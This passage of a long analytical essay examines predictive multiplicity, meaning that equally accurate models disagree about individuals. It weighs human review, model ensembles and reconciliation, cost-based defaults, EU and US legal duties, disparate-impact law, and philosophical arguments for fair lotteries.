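Experiments about courts raise a similar worry about human review itself. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found that people generally saw AI judges as less fair than human judges, but in some circumstances rated a robot court no less fair. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports that people viewed decisions by a human and an AI together much like those by a human alone.

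*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decisions were made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm and kept the final say. According to NJB's seminar notice of the same title, the researchers also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief. Even minimal human review eliminated the fairness gap between human and algorithmic decisions, though among Black liberals it only narrowed the gap. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. If a brief review satisfies people as well as a thorough one, the popularity of human review is poor evidence that reviewers do anything useful.

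### When people prefer the algorithm

One explanation for the popularity of human review is algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 tends to appear after people have seen an algorithm make a mistake. Participants in the survey by Meyer and colleagues saw AIs misclassify cats and dogs but never saw a human expert make an error.

The opposite tendency is *algorithm appreciation*, in which people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore documented it in 2019 among people without special expertise. Henning and Langenbach list studies in which people preferred automated decisions for traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement, but their own participants thought human decisions on admissions were fairer. So the type of task doesn't determine which tendency people show.

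Researchers also measure different things when they study algorithm aversion and appreciation. Some let people choose between a human and an algorithm, some measure how far advice changes a person's own estimate, and others ask how fair a decision seems. Someone might rely heavily on an algorithm when guessing a number and still object to one that decides their bail. With human review, the public may ask for a reviewer out of aversion to algorithms, while the reviewer may follow the algorithm's suggestion out of appreciation or lack of time.

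### An admissions office with two models

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a field experiment by Lee, Alvero, Kizilcec and Joachims, seems to be the most direct test of whether reviewers pass on a model's arbitrariness. It took place at a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Test scores had become optional, applications had risen, and the university gave its admissions officers an algorithmic score to help them decide where to focus. The score ran from 1 to 10, with 10 given to the tenth of applicants with the highest predicted chance of admission. The officers made every final decision.

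The researchers built two models the same way, but trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant from past records, the first model ranked the admitted one higher 86.9% of the time and the second 87.8%. Yet the models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, with an average gap of about one and a half points on the ten-point scale. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see, so they could compare favourable with unfavourable scores without giving anyone a score from a model they knew to be worse.

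The table covers the 14,305 applicants whom the models scored differently. The intervals follow from the published standard errors, and differences are in percentage points.

| Applicants | Admitted if officers saw the lower score | Admitted if officers saw the higher score | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 scored higher (7,166) | 4.20% | 4.48% | +0.29 | −0.65 to 1.23 |
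| Model 2 scored higher (7,139) | 3.71% | 4.27% | +0.56 | −0.34 to 1.46 |
| All (14,305) | 3.96% | 4.38% | +0.42 | −0.23 to 1.07 |

The overall difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw largely did not affect their decisions, and that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But the university admits only 4% of these applicants, so at the top of the interval, the luckier score would raise an applicant's chance of admission by more than a quarter.

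The breakdown by size of disagreement appears to contain a sign error. For applicants whom Model 1 scored higher, the printed effects have the opposite sign from the differences between the admission rates beside them. Where the models differed by three points, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants shown with the higher score and 1.6% of those shown with the lower, a difference of +3.7 percentage points that the paper reports as −3.7. A separate check on applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model has a similar problem. The paper reports an average effect of −0.5 percentage points, but the admission rates differ by about +0.5.

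Correcting the signs does not affect the overall result in the table above. But pooling all applicants whose scores differed by two to six points now gives an effect of about +1.1 percentage points (standard error about 0.4), compared with about −0.5 for a gap of one point. Nobody planned this comparison, and the estimates still vary widely by gap size (at five points they are strongly negative), so this is weak evidence that the score had some influence when the models disagreed by more than one point.

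Even if the true effect is zero, the officers' decisions could still be arbitrary, because the experiment measured only one source of arbitrariness. An officer who tossed a coin for every applicant would show no sensitivity to the score. To measure consistency, the researchers would have needed two officers to judge the same file independently, or one officer to judge it twice. The average effect could also be zero because some officers followed a high score and others distrusted it.

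The result also doesn't show whether the officers chose the right people. Selective admissions have no agreed right answer, and the researchers deliberately defined sensitivity in a way that doesn't need one. Both models learned to predict the university's own past decisions, so any prejudice in those decisions could be present in both scores and in the officers' judgement. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the officers may have thought carefully about the scores and discounted small differences, or may have mostly ignored the scores. If they mostly ignored them, the score would be harmless but also fairly useless.

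The setting also differs from that of the human-review rule. These officers were experienced, read essays and recommendation letters, and treated the score as a rough signal. A bank employee with a queue of referred files and a prominent recommendation on the screen might behave quite differently.

### Reviewers who disagree, defer or add bias

People who judge the same case often reach different answers, a problem that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others call *noise*. In the lender example from the first section, the reviewer judges 70% of the 120 ambiguous applicants correctly. Suppose a second reviewer is equally accurate and makes mistakes independently of the first. They would disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. The decision for about 50 of the 120 applicants would then depend on which reviewer handled the application.

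That is lower than 120, and under these assumptions human review removes more than half of the arbitrariness. Two reviewers could disagree on anywhere from zero files, if they make exactly the same mistakes, to 72, if they never make the same mistake. A lender can find out where its reviewers fall in that range by giving some files to two of them. This test is cheap, and the lender would learn more from it about the value of its reviewers than from any survey of the public.

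Reviewers who rely on the model agree with one another more, but only because they are following the same recommendations. If they approve whatever the first model recommends, human review produces the same decisions as the ignore rule, and the reviewers still have to be paid. Sele and Chugunova (2024) found evidence of something close to this. As Lee and colleagues summarise the experiment, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. Explanations may not solve the problem. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023) found that showing people which features drove a recommendation did not help them tell good recommendations from bad ones. It did change how fair they thought the AI was, which was related to how often they followed it.

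Telling reviewers that the models disagree might discourage this kind of deference, because they would have no single recommendation to follow. The admissions experiment couldn't test this, since the officers saw only one score.

Reviewers can also make decisions worse by departing from an algorithm's recommendation. Lee and colleagues describe Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky, where a reform used risk scores to recommend a default bail decision. Judges overrode the default to set harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. These overrides followed a pattern, and two judges with the same bias might have agreed perfectly, so they weren't arbitrary in the way a coin toss or random seed is.

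Other evidence is more favourable to human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores calls about possible child neglect. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation, and that call screeners reduced this gap to 9%. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that child-welfare workers were less likely to follow a score when the system had displayed the wrong one, even though overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. These workers presumably had information about the family that the score did not reflect, which is the best reason to expect a human to do better than a random choice.

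Results from courts are mixed too. In a randomised trial, Imai and colleagues (2023) found that giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that risk scores did influence sentences in Virginia, but judges were lenient towards young defendants whatever the score, and used the scores less over time. Public safety did not improve as hoped. Human review therefore has no typical effect that a bank or hospital could assume.

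### What referral costs

If a lender refers 12% of its 1,000 applicants to human reviewers, they have 120 files to read. At 20 minutes each (an invented but plausible figure), this takes 40 hours, compared with about 333 hours to read every application. Reviewers who are right 70% of the time decide 84 of the 120 correctly, while the first model or a coin flip would get 60 right. Review therefore adds one correct decision for every five files read, or every 100 minutes of work. At 60% accuracy, each extra correct decision takes ten files, and at 55% it takes twenty.

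Now suppose the lender searches harder for competing models and finds that 44% of its applicants are ambiguous, the figure Marx and colleagues reported for COMPAS. Reviewing those 440 files would take about 147 hours. The first model makes only 150 mistakes among all 1,000 applicants, so it must be right about at least 290 of the 440. If reviewers are right about 70% of them, they get 308 right, a gain of at most 18. The review would take more than three times as long as reviewing 120 files did and produce fewer extra correct decisions.

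The wider search adds many applicants for whom all but one of the good models make the same prediction. Reviewers would probably do better on these easier files than on the original 120, but the model does better on them too. If review time is limited, it is better used on cases where the models are evenly split.

To reduce noise, the lender could have two people read each of the 120 files and bring in a third when they disagree. If all three are right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 78% of the time, or on about 94 of the 120 files. This takes about 290 readings instead of 120, or about 17 more readings for each of the ten extra correct decisions. The gain disappears if the reviewers make the same mistakes. The lender might still want the second reading, since an applicant whose result depends on one employee's mood has a reasonable complaint even if average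 accuracy is good.

### What EU law requires

European law already gives some people a right to have a human review an automated decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them when a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. As Yurrita and colleagues explain, whoever intervenes must have the competence and authority to change the result. An employee who can only pass on the computer's answer would not be enough.

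These rights don't depend on whether the prediction was ambiguous. A rejected applicant can ask for human intervention even if every good model would have rejected them. But an applicant who doesn't know that another model would have accepted them may see no reason to ask, and Article 22 doesn't mention competing models. The human-review rule would send an ambiguous case to a person before anyone complained.

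Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, interpret its output and override it. The article does not require a human to decide each case, and it requires two people to agree only for some uses of remote biometric identification. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, argues that overseeing high-risk systems is too big a task for judges alone.

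Article 14 does not yet apply to most of the decisions discussed here. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the delay covers systems used in employment, education and credit assessment. The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The GDPR's rules remain in force.

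A proposal from February 2026 would connect this oversight to predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, suggest that developers keep a set of equally good models and give their customers a tool to check how far the models disagree about each person. Their measure is the *conflict ratio*, the share of models on the losing side:

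conflict ratio = min(number predicting yes, number predicting no) / number of models.

The ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. An applicant whom 70 of 78 models would accept has a ratio of about 0.10. A bank could send every applicant whose ratio is above a chosen threshold to a human reviewer, and raise the threshold if its staff couldn't keep up.

Checking whether equally good models disagree about a person would take less computation than it sounds. On COMPAS, a set of 500 models gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, close to the 52% that an exhaustive search found with more than two million models of the same type. The researchers had to vary the training data as well as the models' settings, because models trained on identical records agreed too often. Their definition of "equally good" can be generous, however. In an experiment on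 predicting employment, they accepted any model within ten percentage points of the best one, which was right 77.6% of the time, so some of the disagreement may come from models that nobody would want to deploy.

The legal argument rests on provisions that require developers to report a system's performance for "specific persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that a model can't be said to perform reliably for someone if equally accurate models give conflicting predictions about that person. A developer could reply that the Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", and report accuracy by age or sex instead. The researchers present using conflict ratios to choose cases for human oversight as best practice, and say it goes beyond what the Act currently requires of the organisations that use these systems. So in late 2026, a European bank that has never trained a second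 model has no clear legal duty to find out which applicants have ambiguous predictions.

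## Is it fair to ignore the disagreement, improve the model or apply a fixed default?

A lender that can't afford human review of every ambiguous application, and doesn't want to decide at random, can keep using its first model, build a better one or give all ambiguous applications the same answer. Each option gives the lender a different explanation to offer a rejected applicant who learns that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

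### Why this model and not another?

A lender can defend a refusal by saying it used the most accurate model available. Black and colleagues argue that this defence assumes there is only one such model. If several models are equally accurate, accuracy is a reason to use one of them, but not to choose the one that rejected this applicant. They call this a loss of *justifiability*.

The legal scholar Pauline Kim finds the same fact less troubling. As Black and colleagues summarise her argument, nobody is entitled to a particular model over an equally accurate one, so someone who misses out on a job because the employer switched models to reduce racial disparities can't claim that the job was rightfully theirs. Black and colleagues reply that a model's accuracy doesn't justify holding anyone to its unfavourable prediction either. Both points seem right, because an applicant with no right to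 a job could still fairly complain if the employer had thrown away half the applications without thinking about it.

Credit scores may already vary in this way. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale cite a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three US credit bureaus, and they treat the gaps as evidence of arbitrariness. Black and colleagues think predictive multiplicity probably explains much of the difference, assuming the bureaus have similar information and aims. That's a big assumption, because a bureau with different records about someone has a good reason to give a different score. Creel and Hellman don't think one arbitrary refusal wrongs a person who can apply elsewhere. They worry only when many firms use the same model.

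Black and colleagues suggest that developers write down what a model must do besides predict accurately. A lender might require it to use only recent banking activity and to recognise creditworthy applicants at nearly equal rates in every demographic group. Several models may meet these requirements, so the developer also has to choose how to settle their disagreements, such as by a vote or a random draw, and record the reasons. A lender could do all this and end up with the model it already had. The objection is to choosing a model without thinking, so it would not apply to this lender, even though the lender relies on a single model.

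### What a fixed model adds

The ignore rule does have advantages. A fixed model always gives the same answer for the same file, so an auditor can check any past decision, and two applicants with identical files get identical results. A rejected applicant who learns that lower debts would have changed the result can pay some off and expect approval, provided the lender hasn't replaced the model. Black and colleagues say governments have a special legal burden to decide consistently.

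These advantages matter less to someone who is judged only once. The result may depend on a random seed a developer set months earlier under the ignore rule, while under the random rule it depends on a draw made after the application arrives. The applicant did nothing to earn either result and couldn't tell from the decision letter which rule the lender had used.

The rules differ more when we compare people or repeat the decision. If two applicants have identical ambiguous files, separate coin tosses treat them differently half the time. That looks unfair, but few files are identical, and a fixed model can also treat two applicants differently when their incomes differ by a few dollars. If one person applies every year for ten years with an unchanged file, a fixed model that rejects them the first time will reject them every time. A fair coin would reject about one person in a thousand all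 ten times. It would also reward people for reapplying until they were approved, unless the lender kept to the first result.

A lender can get the benefits of a fixed model without ignoring the disagreement. Black and colleagues describe *random model selection*, in which the developer draws one of the good models at random and uses it for everyone. Applicants with identical files then get the same decision, and auditors can rerun every decision. The lender can also prove that it didn't pick the model to disadvantage a particular group, which is hard to prove about an undocumented choice. Even separate draws for each person are auditable if the lender records the random numbers. Determinism is therefore a reason to draw one model for everyone instead of drawing again for each applicant, but it isn't a reason to ignore the disagreement instead of randomising.

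The remaining argument for the ignore rule is that the lender doesn't have to train a second model. That may be enough for small decisions, though even there a fixed answer isn't always best. In an example from Black and colleagues, 70% of models predict that a user will prefer credit card adverts and 30% predict that the user will prefer car adverts. Showing both kinds in those proportions may suit the user better than showing only credit card adverts. But a mortgage applicant gets few chances, and saving the lender some computing time is a poor reason to refuse them a loan.

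### Combining many models

The better-model rule would avoid this problem if a new model could settle the disagreement on its merits. A common approach is to combine the predictions of many models in an *ensemble*. A lender might train 25 models, have each classify an applicant and adopt the majority's answer. Another version averages the models' scores and compares the average with the cut-off. Among fixed yes-or-no rules, the majority vote disagrees least often with a model drawn at random from the set, which is why Black and colleagues favour it for governments and other central authorities.

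The result of a vote depends on which models are included. In *bagging*, a traditional method, the developer trains each model on a random resample of the records, which makes the individual models somewhat worse. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) proposes averaging only over models that perform well on the full training data. Many of these models can be nearly identical, so the researchers remove duplicates and group similar models, which can reverse a decision. Suppose 60 of 100 models make identical predictions and reject an applicant, while the other 40 approve the applicant but differ from one another on other cases. Merging the duplicates changes the vote from 60 to 40 for rejection to 40 to 1 for approval.

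Another lender could also train a new ensemble and get a different answer. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats the ensemble's prediction as random because it depends on which good models the developer happened to train. Suppose 52% of all the good models would approve an applicant. A random sample of 25 models, deciding by majority vote, would approve the applicant only about 58% of the time, while a sample of 1,001 would do so about 90% of the time. If 70% of the models would approve, even 25 models would match the majority's answer about 98% of the time. Ensembles therefore remove most of the instability when a clear majority of models agree, but much less of it when the models are almost evenly split.

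*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) describes a *selective ensemble*, which returns its models' majority answer only if a statistical test shows that the majority is larger than chance would explain. If the vote is closer to even, it gives no answer. With 25 models and the usual 5% standard, at least 18 must agree. When the ensemble answers, there is at most a 5% chance that its answer differs from the majority answer of all the models the training process could produce.

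Someone still has to decide the cases on which the ensemble abstains. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, reports that sending unstable cases to human reviewers eliminates measurable multiplicity. This is true of the cases the models still decide, because the unstable ones are no longer counted. The study didn't examine what doctors did with the cases sent to them or how those patients fared.

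### Reconciling two models

*Reconciliation* uses evidence about outcomes instead of votes. Roth and colleagues introduced it in a 2023 paper, observing that when two models differ substantially about a group of people, at least one must be wrong about the group and can be corrected. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) developed a practical version in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*.

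Suppose model A gives each of 200 past applicants a 0.70 chance of repaying, while model B gives each of them 0.40. The lender held these records back from training and knows that 116 of the 200, or 58%, repaid. Model B was further off, so the lender corrects it. The size of the correction is a compromise between matching the actual outcomes and matching the models' average prediction:

correction = λ × (actual rate − B's average) + (1 − λ) × (models' average − B's average).

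The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.5, the correction is 0.5 × (0.58 − 0.40) + 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.40) = 0.165, which raises B's score to 0.565. The lender keeps the correction only if it reduces B's error on these records, as it does here. When the models disagree in the same direction about a new applicant, the lender adds 0.165 to B's score. With many models, the procedure starts with the pairs that disagree most and repeats until no correction reduces the error.

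In this example, reconciliation has resolved the ambiguity. Both models now predict that people in the group will repay, and the lender has evidence for that prediction. But the prediction is still uncertain for this applicant, because the lender has learned only that about 58% of such people repay.

Haghighat and colleagues combined reconciliation with two other methods. *Local patching* shifts a model's score for a person towards the outcomes of similar people. *Outlier correction* changes the records of people whose outcomes were far from the models' average prediction. On each of four data sets, they trained models of five types, kept the 25 with the lowest squared error and averaged the results over ten runs. They mainly compared the methods with an ensemble that averages all 25 models' scores. They also tried drawing one of the 25 models at random for each person, a version of the random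 rule.

The table gives percentage changes relative to the averaging ensemble. If the ensemble predicts correctly for 680 of 1,000 people, a change of −3.29% means about 22 fewer correct predictions.

| Data set | Accuracy: random model for each person | Accuracy: best single model | Accuracy: reconciliation | Accuracy: all three methods | Disagreement after reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
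| Adult (high income) | −0.95% | +0.37% | +0.28% | +0.25% | −99.67% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | −3.29% | +0.43% | −0.73% | −0.74% | −99.77% |
| Folk Mobility (moving home) | −1.17% | −0.06% | +0.99% | +0.91% | −90.53% |
| Folk Travel (commuting time) | −4.16% | +2.61% | +2.58% | +2.42% | −96.06% |

Disagreement here is the share of people whose scores from two models differ by more than 0.05, averaged over all pairs of models. Reconciliation removed at least nine-tenths of it on every data set without much loss of accuracy. But it was clearly more accurate than the best single model only on Folk Mobility, so the reason to use it is to reduce disagreement rather than to improve accuracy. Local patching alone reduced accuracy on all four data sets, by 0.49% to 4.19%, perhaps because the researchers calculated each patch from only five similar people.

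The random draw was the least accurate option in the table on every data set. One reason is that a random draw is on average only as accurate as the average model, whereas an ensemble can cancel out some of its members' errors. The other is that the 25 models weren't equally accurate. On Folk Travel, the best single model made about 7% more correct predictions than the random draw, so some of the disagreement the study reconciled was between better and worse models.

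### Does agreement remove the arbitrariness?

An applicant could object that the lender has only hidden the disagreement. Voting doesn't change the original models, and Haghighat and colleagues report no change in disagreement for any of the voting methods. A rejected applicant whom 12 of 25 models would have approved sees a single decision that looks certain. Unless the lender keeps the vote count, it may not know the case was close either.

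A vote lets the lender tell an applicant that "most of the good models predict that you would default". That is a better reason than "our model predicts that you would default", particularly when the majority is large. A bare majority is a weak reason, and it may depend on how the lender counts models that are nearly identical.

Reconciliation changes the models themselves, so the agreement it produces is real. But the study measured agreement only within each set of 25 models, and did not test whether a lender that started with different models would reach the same answer about the same person. Haghighat and colleagues describe reconciled predictions as harder to challenge than those of any single model. This is an advantage if the corrections were based on outcomes, but less of an advantage if they simply pulled the models towards their own average, as a low λ does.

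Outlier correction is harder to defend as fair. If someone repaid a loan although the models predicted default with near certainty, the method relabels them as a defaulter in the training data. Some of these records are mistakes, and correcting them may help the models overall. But others are accurate records of unusual people, which a similar applicant would need as evidence that the models are wrong about people like them. A lender that wants its models to agree without this risk could keep the original labels and use only reconciliation, which did about as well by itself.

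### What a mistake costs

After reconciliation, the lender in the example knows that about 58% of a group will repay, and it still has to decide whether to lend to them. A fixed default answers this question by considering what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a person qualifies, *G* the cost of granting the good outcome to someone who doesn't qualify, and *D* the cost of denying it to someone who does. Granting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × G, and denying has an expected cost of p × D. Granting is cheaper when

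(1 − p) × G < p × D, which rearranges to **p > G/(G + D)**.

Suppose a hospital is deciding which patients to test further for a tumour, and missing a tumour is 50 times as bad as doing an unnecessary test. The hospital should then test anyone whose chance of having a tumour is above 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is the standard cut-off in computer science and that it maximises the number of correct predictions. If a bad loan costs a lender five times what a good one earns, the lender should approve only applicants whose chance of repaying is above 5/6, or about 83%.

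The next table applies the rule to 120 ambiguous cases. It assumes that 10% of the patients have tumours and, as in the earlier lending example, that 60% of the loan applicants would repay. The reviewer is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person qualifies.

| Decision | Threshold | Cost of granting all | Cost of denying all | Cost of tossing coins | Cost of using the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
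| Tumour tests (G = 1, D = 50) | 2% | 108 | 600 | 354 | 212 |
| Loans, equal costs (G = 1, D = 1) | 50% | 48 | 72 | 60 | 36 |
| Loans, costly defaults (G = 5, D = 1) | 83% | 240 | 72 | 156 | 94 |

The expected harm from tossing a coin is always halfway between the expected harms of the two defaults. So if the decision-maker knows *p* and agrees on how harmful each kind of mistake is, one default is always at least as good as chance. Anyone who defends the random rule in such a case needs an argument about something other than the harm from mistakes. The reviewer also does worse than a default when one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other, though a sensible doctor would take that difference into account and order more tests than this reviewer does.

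Setting the right threshold can also change which cases are ambiguous. If two models score a scan at 0.60 and 0.40, the case is ambiguous at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.02 the patient gets the test under either model. Scores of 0.01 and 0.03 lead to the same decision at 0.5 but different decisions at 0.02. A hospital should therefore choose its threshold before it counts its ambiguous predictions.

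The result depends on whose losses the formula counts. When a lender refuses a reliable borrower, it loses some interest, but the borrower may lose a house. If we count the borrower's loss and raise *D* from 1 to 5, the loan threshold falls from 83% to 50%, and the lender should approve all 120 applicants instead of refusing them all. A bad loan can also hurt the borrower, and counting that harm would raise *G*. The lender can state its estimates openly, so an applicant or regulator can dispute them. That makes a considered default easier to justify than an unexamined model, even though it always resolves doubtful cases against the same side.

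### Defaults by accident and by law

A system that abstains from deciding about a loan or a medical test usually applies the default-bad rule in effect, because the person gets nothing until someone acts. Abstaining has the opposite effect when the decision is about a penalty, since a taxpayer avoids an audit if nobody selects them for one.

US credit rules allow a default-bad rule when information is missing. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official guidance, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender may refuse an incomplete application if the lender lacks enough data to decide and the applicant could have supplied the missing facts. The lender may instead send a notice asking for them. The comparison with ambiguous predictions is limited because an applicant who can supply missing facts still can't make two models agree. The guidance also describes lenders who score applications and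 have a person assess those in a "gray band" between approval and refusal, which is close to the human-review rule.

When resources are scarce, an organization can't give everyone with an ambiguous prediction the favorable outcome, and it may not be able to follow the 2% threshold either. If a hospital has 40 appointments for follow-up scans and 120 patients with ambiguous results, it can't scan them all, even if they all exceed the threshold. It could raise the threshold until only 40 patients remain, but this works only if it can rank them reliably, and disagreement between the models is a reason to doubt the ranking. If it can't rank them, it needs another way to choose, such as waiting time or a lottery. It could always refuse all 120, but that would leave the 40 appointments unused.

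Courts have long used burdens of proof as defaults for cases of doubt. A criminal court that is left with reasonable doubt acquits, which is a default-good rule for the defendant. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should acquit anyone whose chance of being innocent is above 1/11, or about 9%, and convict only when it is at least 91% sure of guilt. In most civil cases the threshold is close to 50%, and the claimant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Courts don't calculate these probabilities, but they weigh the harms of the two errors in a similar way.

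In law, the parties know the burden of proof in advance, and whoever bears it can bring evidence to meet it. A lender's default often lacks both features. An applicant who doesn't know their case was ambiguous has neither advantage. A lender could come closer to legal practice by publishing its default and telling affected applicants what further evidence would change the result.

### What US lenders must explain

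US lenders already have to give some explanation when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to send a written notice that either gives specific reasons or tells applicants they can ask for them, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

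However, the reasons don't have to explain much. The CFPB guidance allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the time was too short or why it matters. The lender must name the factors that actually affected the decision, even if their link to creditworthiness is unclear. It can therefore comply without justifying its choice of model. Under the random rule, a notice that listed only the applicant's debts would probably be inaccurate, because the draw also determined the result. The guidance doesn't discuss lotteries, so this is an inference from the requirement to give the actual reasons.

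The duty to give reasons is still in force as of December 2026, though the CFPB has withdrawn some of its advice on how to comply. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on explaining decisions made with complex algorithms and a 2023 circular on using sample forms, both withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The CFPB's summary of its 2026 amendments to the regulation mentions no change to the notices that give these reasons.

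### Is there a duty to search for a fairer model?

US discrimination law has offered another way to decide which model to choose. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a policy can be illegal because it harms a protected group disproportionately, even if nobody intended it to. Dai and colleagues describe three steps in such a case. First, the person suing shows that, for example, a bank approves more men than women. The bank then argues that its model is a business necessity, usually because it is as accurate as possible. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory model would have served the bank as well.

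Predictive multiplicity weakens the bank's defence at the second step. If equally accurate models produce different gaps between groups, the bank can't assume that a model with a smaller gap would be less accurate. Black and other researchers have since argued, in a paper that Dai and colleagues summarise, that companies should therefore have to search for less discriminatory models before deploying one, instead of waiting for someone to sue.

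Whether such a duty is worthwhile depends on how much a search can achieve. Dai and colleagues studied this with three standard data sets by starting from an accurate model and making the changes to its predictions that reduced accuracy least. For example, if a person has a 52% chance of repaying, predicting default instead is right 48% of the time, so the switch loses only 0.04 correct predictions on average. They found that a model could eliminate the gap in favourable predictions while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy on the German Credit and Heritage Health data, and slightly more than two points on the Adult data. Models drawn at random from the acceptable ones were much less fair than the best, so a developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find the fairest model.

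These are upper limits on what real lenders could do. The researchers allowed any assignment of yes and no to the people in the data, including ones that no normal training method would produce. Their search also used group membership directly, and legal scholars disagree about when that is lawful. A more realistic search on German Credit trained many ordinary models and kept one of the fairest. It reduced the gap by 46% with a tolerance of two percentage points.

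This kind of search changes the predictions for people near the cut-off, many of whom probably have ambiguous predictions. The lender then approves some borderline members of the disadvantaged group and may refuse some from the other group, so the search can work like a default that depends on the group. It also gives the lender a public reason for its choice of model. It may not settle individual complaints, so Singh and Castillo list finding less discriminatory models and resolving arbitrariness as separate goals.

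US lenders now face considerably less legal pressure to search. A CFPB rule issued on April 22, 2026, and effective July 21, removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and states that the credit law does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

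Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair-housing groups, community groups and two firms filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and that the written arguments run until January 12, 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second on October 29. Lenders can follow the revised regulation unless a court sets the rule aside.

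State law may still require more. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

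## Why do many philosophers regard lotteries as fair?

The random rule did worst, or tied for worst, in the survey by Meyer and colleagues, but philosophers have defended decisions by lot for decades. Their examples come from ordinary life and medicine, such as two authors who can't both come first on a paper, or a hospital with one kidney and two patients who need it equally. The political theorist Peter Stone opens *On Fair Lotteries* (2008) with James Watson and Francis Crick, who tossed a coin to decide whose name would come first on a paper about DNA.

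A coin toss seems natural there, but it is surprisingly hard to say why it is better than just picking someone. Suppose it would be equally good for Ann or Ben to get the kidney, and call that value V. The expected value of a coin toss is then

0.5 × V + 0.5 × V = V,

which is what the hospital would achieve by handing the kidney to Ann. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, explains that standard decision theory permits someone to toss a coin only when they are indifferent between the options, and never requires it. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this misses something when the options affect different people. Tossing the coin seems fairer to Ben than giving Ann the kidney outright, so it should come out as better, not merely as good.

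### Broome's argument from claims

The philosopher John Broome offered the best-known explanation. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he argued that a utilitarian approach can't account for the fairness of random choice, and he developed his alternative in *Fairness* (1990).

Broome divides the reasons for giving someone a good into two kinds. Some are duties owed to that person, which he calls *claims*. A sick patient has a claim to a doctor's attention, and students have a claim to proper teaching. Other reasons are not duties to that person. If treating Ann first would please the hospital's donors, that may be a reason to treat her first, but she can't complain of unfairness if the hospital ignores it. Claims can come from need, desert, a right, a debt of gratitude or several of these together. Unlike an absolute right, a claim doesn't settle what to do by itself.

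The next premise is that fairness requires people to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. If two people share £100 for equal work, each should get £50, and if one did three times as much, they should get £75 and £25. Fairness is then purely comparative, so according to Broome, two equal claimants who both get nothing have received perfectly fair treatment, though they may have other grounds for complaint. He thinks people also ought to satisfy claims, but as a separate requirement from fairness.

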